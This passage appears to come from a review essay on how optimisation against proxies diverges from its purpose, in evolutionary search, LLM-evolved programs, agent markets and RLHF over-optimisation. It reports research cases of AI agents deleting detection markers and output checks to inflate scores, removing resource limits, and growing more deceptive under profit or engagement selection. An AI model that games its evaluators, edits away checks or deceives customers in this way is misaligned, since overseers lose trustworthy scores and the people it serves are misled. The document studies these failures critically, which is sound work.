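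Trying to fix the evaluator had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added the evolved images to the training data as a separate category, retrained the classifier and ran evolution again. For photographed objects, the classifier's median confidence in the evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. For digits, evolution still produced images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, even after many rounds of retraining.

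Engineers met a similar problem when they replaced slow simulations, such as those of airflow over a turbine blade, with fast learned approximations called surrogates. In *A Framework for Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (2002), Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff showed that evolution converges to the wrong design if the surrogate has false optima. They compared applying the true evaluation to some candidates in every generation with applying it to all candidates in some generations. To decide how often to use it, they ran the search in cycles and adjusted the number of generations that used the true evaluation, raising it when the surrogate's recent error was large and lowering it when the error was small.

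The true evaluation also helps decide which designs survive, so it is not a reference measure here. Checking the outcome independently requires another measurement that the search never uses.

### Control scores in molecule design

Renz, Van Rompaey, Wegner and colleagues (2019) built such a check in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. Drug designers often let a program generate molecules and keep those that a learned classifier predicts to be active against a disease-related protein. For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues divided the known active and inactive molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers:

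- The first learned from one half, and its predicted probability of activity was the *optimisation score* that guided the search.
- The second learned from the same half with a different random seed. Its prediction was the *model control score*.
- The third learned from the other half, and its prediction was the *data control score*.

All three models had the same design and the same task, but the search had access only to the optimisation score. The search used a genetic algorithm in some runs and a neural network trained on its own best outputs in others. Renz and colleagues recorded all three scores as it proceeded. A gap between the optimisation score and the model control score indicates that the search is exploiting quirks of one training run. A further gap between the two control scores indicates that it is exploiting quirks of one sample of molecules. Both gaps appeared as the optimisation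 score climbed towards its maximum and the control scores levelled off lower, with the data control score usually the lowest.

In *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed the diagnosis. They pointed out that the classifiers already disagreed before any optimisation. Among real molecules that no classifier had trained on, those with a high optimisation score often had lower control scores, and this disagreement roughly predicted the gaps seen during the search. They attributed the gaps to the classifiers, which had learned from small and uneven data. When they used data and classifiers for which the scores agreed better from the start, the search produced molecules with high values on all three scores.

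A gap alone cannot settle the matter, because in the regressional case the gaps widen while the molecules improve. Suppose that true activity has a variance of 1, that the choice of training data adds independent errors with a variance of 0.5, and that the random seed adds independent errors with a variance of 0.25. For each point that selection adds to the optimisation score, the model control score gains 0.86 points (1.5/1.75), while the data control score and true activity each gain 0.57 (1/1.75). A gap is informative only when compared with the gap among unselected molecules with equally high scores.

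In the same example, the data control score tracks true activity exactly only because the example assumes that the two halves of the data have independent errors. If chemists tested mainly a few families of compounds, both halves share that bias, and a search that exploits it raises all three scores together. Both papers rely on predictions throughout, so their results cannot show how large this shared error is. Control scores take little enough computation to record at every step, which makes them useful for finding when a search begins to exploit errors in its score, but laboratory tests of a few molecules are still needed even when the control scores show no problem.

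### Language models as the source of variation

In recent systems, a language model writes the variants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents, each a program that calls a fixed language model. In every iteration, an agent edits its own code to produce a new agent. Agents with high benchmark scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent that can still edit code stays in an archive and keeps some chance of reproducing. Over 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

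The second benchmark, Polyglot, gives a rough measure of how much the proxy overstated the winning agent's improvement. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agent therefore did improve, but its gain on the full benchmark was only about 70% as large. The full benchmark presumably includes the 50 tasks, so the gain on tasks the search had never used would be slightly smaller still.

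In a separate run of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues tried to select against a fault in the underlying model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without running the tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code write special markers into the log at each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The evaluator tested each agent on only three tasks, and the maximum score was 2.0.

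Agent 96 scored 1.67 without any exploit. Its lineage had improved tool-call logging and tried several remedies, including removing invented tool results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had deleted the code that wrote them, so the detector found nothing.

How quickly this happened depends on whether we count iterations or successive modifications. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, the exploit appeared around iteration 114, but agent 114 was only two modifications away from the starting agent. The archive kept early agents available as parents, so an exploit within two modifications of the start could have appeared at almost any time. The agents could not see the checking functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when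 these functions were visible, but they give no counts.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on timing. As a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. This KV cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so an eviction policy discards the entries that seem least important. Poudel and colleagues evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source engine in which a language model proposes edits to a program. The proxy was the model's score on part of RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts, with most of the cache discarded.

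Two of four 500-iteration runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The researchers became suspicious because the model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. Both policies were keeping the whole cache, because the search had deleted a five-character expression that cut a ranked list down to its top entries. The evaluator did not check how many entries a policy returned. With the expression restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' best valid policy.

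A later run had a budget of 1,500 iterations and took about three weeks. At iteration 1073 its best program scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded, within about half a point of the best valid policy. By iteration 1264 the best program scored 95.6, again matching an uncompressed model and again because of the missing expression. A developer with a budget of 1,000 iterations would not have seen this failure. The search had not kept the earlier program as its result, so Poudel and colleagues went back to iteration 1073 and reported that one.

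In this run, the deleted expression was in a part of the program that comments marked as closed to editing. However, the standard instructions to the language model did not mention this restriction, and OpenEvolve applied edits outside the permitted block as well as inside it.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three evolutionary frameworks on ten problems in computer systems. It reports that exploits were more frequent, and harder to spot, when the language model could rewrite the whole file than when it proposed small edits. In one problem, assigning models to processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In another, a program meant to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. The paper doesn't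 report how often exploits occurred with either kind of edit.

Their explanation is that small edits leave the surrounding code alone, since the memory limit can sit outside the editable block. This protects the limit only if the software enforces the block, and the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used did not. A small edit can still do harm. A limit on the number of changed lines, which Cheng and colleagues compare to a KL penalty, would have allowed the five-character deletion. Poudel and colleagues instead made the evaluator check the output. It now rejects any policy that returns the wrong number of entries as invalid and gives it no score.

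Such a check covers only the failures that someone has thought of. When Cheng and colleagues evolved a program to spread work evenly over the parts of a large model, one candidate achieved a good balance by giving 97% of those parts no weight. They then required every part to receive at least one copy. They also varied the feedback given to a search on a scheduling problem. With only the total cost, the search reduced costs by 7.7%. Adding the five worst scenarios increased the reduction to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every scenario gave only 10.2%, which they attribute to overfitting. This result comes from a single problem and doesn't involve an exploit, but it suggests, like the visible checking functions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, that detailed information about the evaluator can make a search worse at its purpose.

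Prompts can change as abruptly as programs. Wahi describes a production case in which an automated search revised the prompt of a system that identifies defects and explains its findings. A single mutation raised the proxy, an automated judge's pass rate for the explanations, from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The reference measure, precision in identifying defects, did not change. In another incident, corrupted labels led the search to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. Once a team accepts such a prompt, every later answer depends on it, so a monitor has no gradual spread to detect. The team can, however, read the change before accepting it.

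### Evolving the evaluator

All these searches held their evaluator fixed until a person noticed the fault. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. In each epoch of the search, one frozen evaluator scores every agent while rival evaluators develop. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores better on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. After a replacement, the search deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

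Without the anchor, agents and evaluators could drift together towards whatever pleases both. Iacob and colleagues prove a simple bound. If Q is an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor task and every estimate of Q is within η of the truth, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

so a replacement can lose at most twice the estimation error. The bound applies to examples like those in the anchor. An evaluator can grade human-written papers well and still fall for a trick that only evolved papers contain.

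To deal with this, Iacob and colleagues add an adversarial pool. When a reviewer is replaced, the papers it accepted from the evolving writers become test cases, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. With a fixed evaluation standard, the evolved reviewer accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The reviewer evolved with the pool accepted both at similar rates and still matched 80% of the known decisions. The method is crude because it treats every paper in the pool as one to reject, including any that deserved acceptance. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on the human-written papers.

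Deleting the old scores was necessary. In a control run that kept them, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents (rank correlation of at least 0.90), so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Similarly, if a developer repaired a faulty evaluator in the middle of a run, the policies that scored 95.6 by keeping the entire cache would stay at the top of the archive until someone rescored them.

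The evidence that the agents improved is strongest for programming, where the benchmark's own tests on held-out tasks serve as the reference measure. The co-evolved agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. For scientific papers, acceptance rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but no human judged the papers. All four reviewers were language models, and one came from the same search. The acceptance rate rose even with the strictest reviewer, from 1% to 5%.

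For proofs, the co-evolved prover had a higher average grade than a hand-built system, 4.33 against 4.07 out of 7. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the co-evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. The co-evolved prover also earned full marks on fewer proofs, 48.3% compared with 55.0%, but the standard errors are above six points, so this difference may be due to chance. Iacob and colleagues show that evolving evaluators can produce better programmers, but they do not count exploits in either kind of search, so their results don't show whether evolving evaluators makes a case like agent 114 less likely.

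### The runs in which nothing went wrong

The cases above show that exploits occur and what they look like, but not how common they are, because researchers write up the search that deleted its test files and rarely mention the ones that ended normally. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so a tally of their collection would measure what surprised people. Zhang and colleagues describe one run on hallucination. Cheng and colleagues ran ten problems with three frameworks and two language models, three times each, for a total of 180 runs of up to 100 iterations. Counting the exploits in those runs would have given the best available estimate, but the paper gives only a few examples.

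Published reports of runs without exploits would also be informative. If none of n independent runs contains an exploit, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three such runs therefore exclude almost nothing, and it takes about thirty to exclude rates above 10%.

Poudel and colleagues come closest to such a count, because they also report their unsuccessful runs. They describe nine completed runs of 500 iterations or more, three of which ended with an invalid winner. This is three exploits in about 5,500 rewrites, or one in 1,800. With so few events, the data are compatible with any rate from one in 600 to one in 9,000. The runs also differed in their starting programs and in how much of the program the language model was supposed to change, and some may have taken place after the evaluator was repaired. Still, this is a measured value for a rate that theorists have to assume,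 and it is high enough that a search of ordinary length is likely to find an exploit if its evaluator has a similar gap.

It also counts only the exploits that somebody noticed. A policy that keeps the whole cache is easy to spot because it performs the same as the uncompressed model. One that kept 20% of the cache instead of the permitted 12% would have scored slightly better than its rivals and looked like an ordinary improvement. Poudel and colleagues found the fault by inspecting which tokens the policies kept and then reading the code. A second agent might also do this work, but nobody starts it until a score looks odd.

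Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, avoided the problem of unreported runs by testing for loopholes that were already known. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators closed these loopholes, and rewarded a language model for good outcomes under the old rules without asking it to look for loopholes. With the same number of attempts, population search over prompts rediscovered 53.4% of the known loopholes, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.3%, and sampling all the attempts at once, with no evolution, rediscovered 53.8%.

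Population search found exploits sooner than the single large draw but, by the end of the budget, had found no more of them. The first strategy it discovered matched 43% of the known loopholes on average, compared with 34% for the single large draw. A language model decided whether a strategy matched a loophole, and it agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 checked cases. Every one of these environments contains a loophole by design, so the percentages measure how readily a search finds an exploit that exists. None of these studies measures how often an ordinary evaluator contains one.

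## Language-model agents selected for profit, sales or engagement

Evaluators are written to measure quality, but profit, sales and attention measure it only indirectly. A seller makes money whenever customers pay more than the goods cost, whether or not the goods work. Researchers have begun to test how such proxies affect language-model agents, using simulated markets, audiences and crowds of users. Some of these experiments don't include a population, so they provide little evidence about how fast populations diverge.

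### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the simplest of the markets. Each run began with 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each question). In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as 60494 × 65125 − 15306 × 43936. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free. In the other, each output token (a word or part of a word) cost one unit and wrong answers carried no penalty.

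An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a language model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five agents with the highest profit per round. The agents were not given the payment rule or any feedback and had no memory, so they could not adapt their own behaviour to the incentives. The rewriting model was given no information about the market. In a neutral control, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts were rewritten from those of randomly chosen agents.

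| Condition (means of ten runs) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

If the purpose is correct answers, the token market diverged from it, because selection for profit made the agents cheaper and far less accurate. The control's rise in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.12), but it is large enough to affect the interpretation of the other rows. It suggests that the rewriting model tends to make prompts more elaborate, which helps accuracy. If so, selection in the token market lowered accuracy while rewriting raised it, and the 27-point fall from the first round understates the effect of selection. Final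 accuracy in that market was 57 points below the control's, but this gap isn't an exact measure of the effect either, since rewriting may act differently on prompts that already demand brevity. In the market that fined errors, selection and rewriting probably both raised accuracy, so selection may account for only about half of the improvement.

Accuracy fell in the token market because the model needs to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off its separate reasoning mode, so it could only do this in text that cost money. Tokens per answer and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral control, so the correlation comes from the model and not from selection. Accuracy was therefore a trait correlated with answer length, and its fall was a correlated response.

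The correlation predicted the effect of selection well, because agents had no lasting differences except their prompts, which their offspring inherited. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because the link between showing working and accuracy was already well known. A company that pays for tokens in a less familiar task may not know which traits are linked to token use.

Late in the token market, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included "Double-check your calculations". Anyone reading the prompts would have seen how the population was changing without grading any answers.

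### How quickly the arithmetic market changed

The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, or about 50 per run, which is two and a half turnovers of the population. Agents answered 500 questions in that time. In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose by 57 points with only about 19 replacements, less than one full turnover. Some of its first agents already answered well and stayed.

The payment rules limit how early the fall in token use could begin. An average agent in the first round of the token market used 309 tokens and earned 100 units, so it lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. To fail by the second round, an agent had to average more than 600 tokens per answer, so selection could have changed little before the third or fourth round. Selection was still active when the run stopped. Average use in the last round was 160 tokens, above the break-even point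 of 100, so most agents were probably still losing money.

Even an observer who graded every answer would have had trouble seeing the fall quickly. Twenty answers per round give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Comparing two blocks of five rounds, with 100 answers in each, would reveal a drop of about 13 points, half of the total fall. Even this assumes that answers are independent, but agents that share a recent ancestor tend to make the same mistakes. A developer could do better by testing each new prompt on a few hundred extra problems, but nothing in the market itself would prompt anyone to run those tests.

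Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent back to one of the original 20. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The leading founder's line made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% in the control, which had nearly the same turnover. Under the takeover formula, growth from one agent in 20 to 93% in two and a half turnovers corresponds to a reproductive advantage w of about nine. The same formula gives an apparent w of about 2.4 for the leading line in the control, though no prompt there had any advantage. Small populations always produce a leading line by chance, so estimating w from a line chosen because it ended up leading overstates its advantage.

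The loss of founders also leaves a developer with no other current line to continue from, though saved copies of the old prompts would solve this. A rapid loss of founders isn't evidence of whether the population is getting better or worse, because strong selection on a good proxy would cause it too.

These results come from one model and one task. Pilgrim and colleagues tuned the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot, and chose a task difficulty that left room for accuracy to rise or fall. They didn't test a market that priced tokens and errors together, as most buyers would want. They present the experiment as one set of conditions sufficient for such a change.

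Another model might respond differently to the same selection rule. In an earlier experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues discuss, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a donation game for ten generations and kept the top half of the agents in each. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral control, so a bias in how agents wrote new strategies could have caused these changes.

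### Training on simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected messages rather than agents. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social-media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and each of twenty personas played by GPT-4o mini commented on both and chose one.

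El and Zou used these choices in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task. The proxy was the audience's choice. For a reference measure, they used GPT-4o to flag messages that misrepresented a product, spread disinformation, used populist rhetoric or encouraged unsafe behaviour. The table gives the results for text feedback. Win rates are against the untrained model, so 50% means no gain.

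| Task and flagged behaviour | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: flagged messages | Llama: win rate | Llama: flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.69% to 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
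| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60% to 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% to 1.37% |

The paper's abstract reports these changes more strikingly, as a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure is in percentage points, since the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests. The second is a relative increase, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. Both figures are correct, but they are on different scales, so their ratio is meaningless.

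Two of the abstract's other pairings also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

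Many of the absolute changes are small. Llama's misrepresentation, for example, rose from about 23 pitches to about 27. If each set of 1,024 messages is treated as an independent sample, only three of the 20 differences between a trained and an untrained model exceed two standard errors. Two are increases in Qwen's social-media disinformation, one under each training method, and the third is a decrease in Llama's disinformation on the same task. Still, 18 of the 20 differences are increases, which would be surprising if training had no effect, even allowing for the models and messages that the comparisons share. El and Zou report standard deviations from three runs of the GPT-4o check, but these don't measure variation between training runs.

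It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to selection. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, the largest relative increase in that task, but its win rate was 50.08%, so the extra false claims brought no extra sales. Fine-tuning on any of its own pitches might have had a similar effect. A neutral control, trained on a randomly chosen pitch from each pair, would test this, but El and Zou compare only with the untrained model.

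El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and education level instead of a biography. The proxy gains reappeared and were mostly larger. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Rejection fine-tuning had more than doubled Qwen's social-media disinformation with the first audience, but reduced it by 12% with the second. So whether a side effect increases or decreases depends partly on the audience, even when the task and training method stay the same.

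The gain in sales carried over to real people. When shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated audience. They judged the descriptions without having the product, so they could not be disappointed by a feature that turned out to be invented.

The experiment contains only one round of weak selection. Choosing the better of two candidates raises the expected score by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. With one example per item and 16 examples per update, a single pass through 1,024 items takes 64 updates. El and Zou measured only the start and the end, so their results show that side effects can appear after light training, but not when they begin.

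### Does training for profit make agents lie?

Two later experiments approach this question with different measures of honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over groceries. Each agent had a private limit, the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept. A language model that knew both limits rated how truthfully the agents spoke about them, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Before training, agents scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both limits and their opponent didn't.

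Despite this dishonesty, the better-informed agent usually got less than half of the available gain, because it gave way to its opponent's extreme opening offers. Reinforcement learning on profit then made the agents better at bargaining and even less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers together, each to increase its own profit, the results favoured sellers and the two sides' combined gain fell. The combined gain in this game depends only on whether a deal is reached, so the fall means that more negotiations failed.

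*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that none of the rewards aligned with a company's interests increased lying beyond noise when used in further training. In the test, a customer-service agent deals with someone who is owed a refund or another remedy that the company would rather not give. A neutral question before the conversation checks that the model knows what the customer is owed, and only cases that pass are counted, which excludes most false statements that stem from ignorance. Rewards for honesty reduced lying. Training on grades for successful deception made lies more effective in conversations without a business incentive, but did not make lying more frequent when there was one.

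The knowledge check may explain part of the disagreement with El and Zou. In one of their examples, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. These could be invented details that the audience liked, rather than statements the model "knew" to be false. The customer gets an incorrect pitch either way, but a monitoring test designed to catch deliberate lies could miss a model that has only become less careful with facts.

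### One revision in the Bidding Arena

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite their own instructions. In the paper's Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule, and the client sees only what the bidders say. After a session, an agent reviews the transcript, works out why it won or lost, and revises its instructions. GPT-4o plays both the client and a separate auditor, which can read the private profiles and counts the false claims.

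With instructions that didn't mention deception, the average win rate across six models and 50 bidding scenarios rose from 6% to 37%. The agents' abilities hadn't changed, so the additional contracts came from better presentation. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%, because it was already high. The share of conversational turns containing a falsehood is more informative, and it rose from 48% to 63%.

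Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because it has no population. Each agent has one successor, and nothing removes the unsuccessful ones. The agents also revised their instructions only once, a limit Ying and colleagues set to exclude longer-term changes. The experiment therefore compares behavior before and after a single revision and can't measure a rate of spread. An agent that knows it lost and considers why is also learning from feedback, which wasn't possible in the arithmetic market.

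The result also does not show that lying was necessary. When Ying and colleagues told agents to revise towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, with falsehoods in about 40% of turns compared with 82% under neutral revision. However, the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it counts deceptive claims.

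Their evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better between tasks than honest ones is also limited. They tried strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Qwen's deceptive strategy won in all nine, while its honest strategy won in about six.

### Imitation among 512 simulated users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates selection through 512 users who copy each other. Each user has an assistant based on one of three language models and gives it a general instruction to serve either the group or its owner. The assistants play games in which selfish choices, such as using up a shared resource, benefit the individual but harm the group. Before the games, the models wrote thousands of strategies for the two instructions and turned them into short programs.

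After the games, each user looks at another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and direction. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other user earned on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets the selection pressure. Occasional random changes keep all the options available. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times per setting, for 2,000 generations each time, and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

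| Game | Groups of 4: users with a group-serving assistant | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with a group-serving assistant | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Unlike in the arithmetic market, each user's payoff here is a fair measure of what that user wants. The divergence is from the group's purpose, so monitoring each assistant separately, by whether it serves its owner, would not detect it.

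Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. With four members, some groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, earn a lot and attract imitators. In groups of 64 this almost never happens. The rules of the public-goods game also contribute. A cooperator gives up one unit and gets back 2/n from its own contribution, where n is the group size, so it loses half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 units in a group of 64.

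Selection did not cause all of the lost welfare. When Willis and colleagues put 64 of Gemini's group-serving strategies together in the shared-resource game, without imitation, welfare reached only 50%. Those strategies did well in groups of four but not in the larger group.

The 2,000 generations can't be converted into months or years. Willis and colleagues state that they are describing where the population tends to settle, not how long a real one would take to get there. The speed depends on β, a parameter of the copying rule. With a constant payoff gap of 0.1, the choice with the higher payoff would take about 90 generations to go from 1% of users to half if β = 1, and about ten if β = 10. They used β = 1 because it is standard in this kind of model, and they found that the results depend on β, though large groups did worse at every value they tried. Even if β were measured, converting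 generations into time would require knowing how often people compare assistants and switch. The model also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, both of which would slow the change.

### Would this happen outside the laboratory?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in the wild will eventually meet the three conditions for natural selection, and that selection will then favour selfish behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warned that AI able to evolve could cause a new major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. Boudry and Friederich (2025), however, questioned how much natural selection can explain about the development of advanced AI. Boudry (2026), replying to Müller and colleagues, called present systems domesticated rather than feral and judged that they are "not yet" a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues answered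 that the threat is too serious to judge by intuition. Pilgrim and colleagues built their market partly because this debate had so little experimental evidence.

The main disagreement is over whether models selected this way are more like domestic animals or feral ones. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, so they can favour docile ones and end a line that turns out badly. Feral animals reproduce without that control, and any trait that helps them do so will spread. Today developers choose which models to copy and can refuse some uses. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, although they note that no comparable restriction covers sales or social-media engagement. An argument based on wild populations may not apply where people have this kind of control.

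In the arithmetic market, the change took only about 50 replacements and required no ambition or planning by the agents, which supports the view that the conditions for selection are easy to meet. But Pilgrim and colleagues created those conditions themselves. They made replacement automatic, left the prompts unread during the run and included no customer who might stop paying for wrong answers. They accept that agents this inaccurate would be less likely to survive where buyers check the work, but reply that in some fields buyers can't or don't check.

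Domestication also doesn't guarantee that a population will keep serving its purpose. The token market was a breeding programme in Boudry's sense, since people wrote the payment rule and could have stopped the market at any time, yet accuracy still collapsed. Dog breeders who selected for flat faces produced animals that struggle to breathe, even though they controlled the breeding throughout. A population can diverge from its purpose whether developers or an open market decide which agents get copied. Control mainly affects whether people can correct the divergence, because developers who notice it can change the rule or return to an earlier version, which nobody can do with agents that copy themselves.

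## Training runs in which the onset was timed

The faster the proxy and the reference measure separate, the less time developers have to notice. Researchers can time the separation most precisely in reinforcement learning, because they can score a model's answers on both measures at every training step (each update of its weights). Nearly all of these studies follow one model at a time, so they measure how fast an exploit spreads through that model's outputs. It may spread through a population of separate models at a different rate.

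### The over-optimisation curves

The standard curves come from the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the language model had 1.2 billion. The researchers plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting model, separately for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

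KL is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. At 10 nats, the answers are typically about 22,000 times as probable as they were at the start. For small changes to a model, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, which behaves more like an ordinary distance.

The gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed these two curves:

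Best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger a increases the early gain, and a larger b makes the gain fade sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

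| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 × peak distance | 2.7 × peak distance |

KL grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore return to its starting level around step 2,700. The decline is slow at first, with 97% of the peak gain remaining at step 1,250 and 89% at step 1,500. A developer who waits for a 10% fall has therefore trained for about 50% more steps than was useful.

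Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still held for up to 60,000. In principle, a developer could fit a and b early in a run and forecast the peak. Under reinforcement learning, small errors in a or b can shift this forecast substantially, because the peak depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 3, overestimating b by a tenth places the peak about a quarter too early. The formula also breaks down near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. It describes only the gold score, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the one developers can see.

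Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its starting version. In these experiments the penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given distance from the starting version the gold score was the same as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

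Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help more. They calculate that if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score is b d log k higher than with a single proxy. The peak lies k times as far out, because each stage can run to its own peak. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test, and it can't hold for very short stages.

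### What later work changed

Direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with quality measured by GPT-4 comparing the models' answers with human-written ones. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

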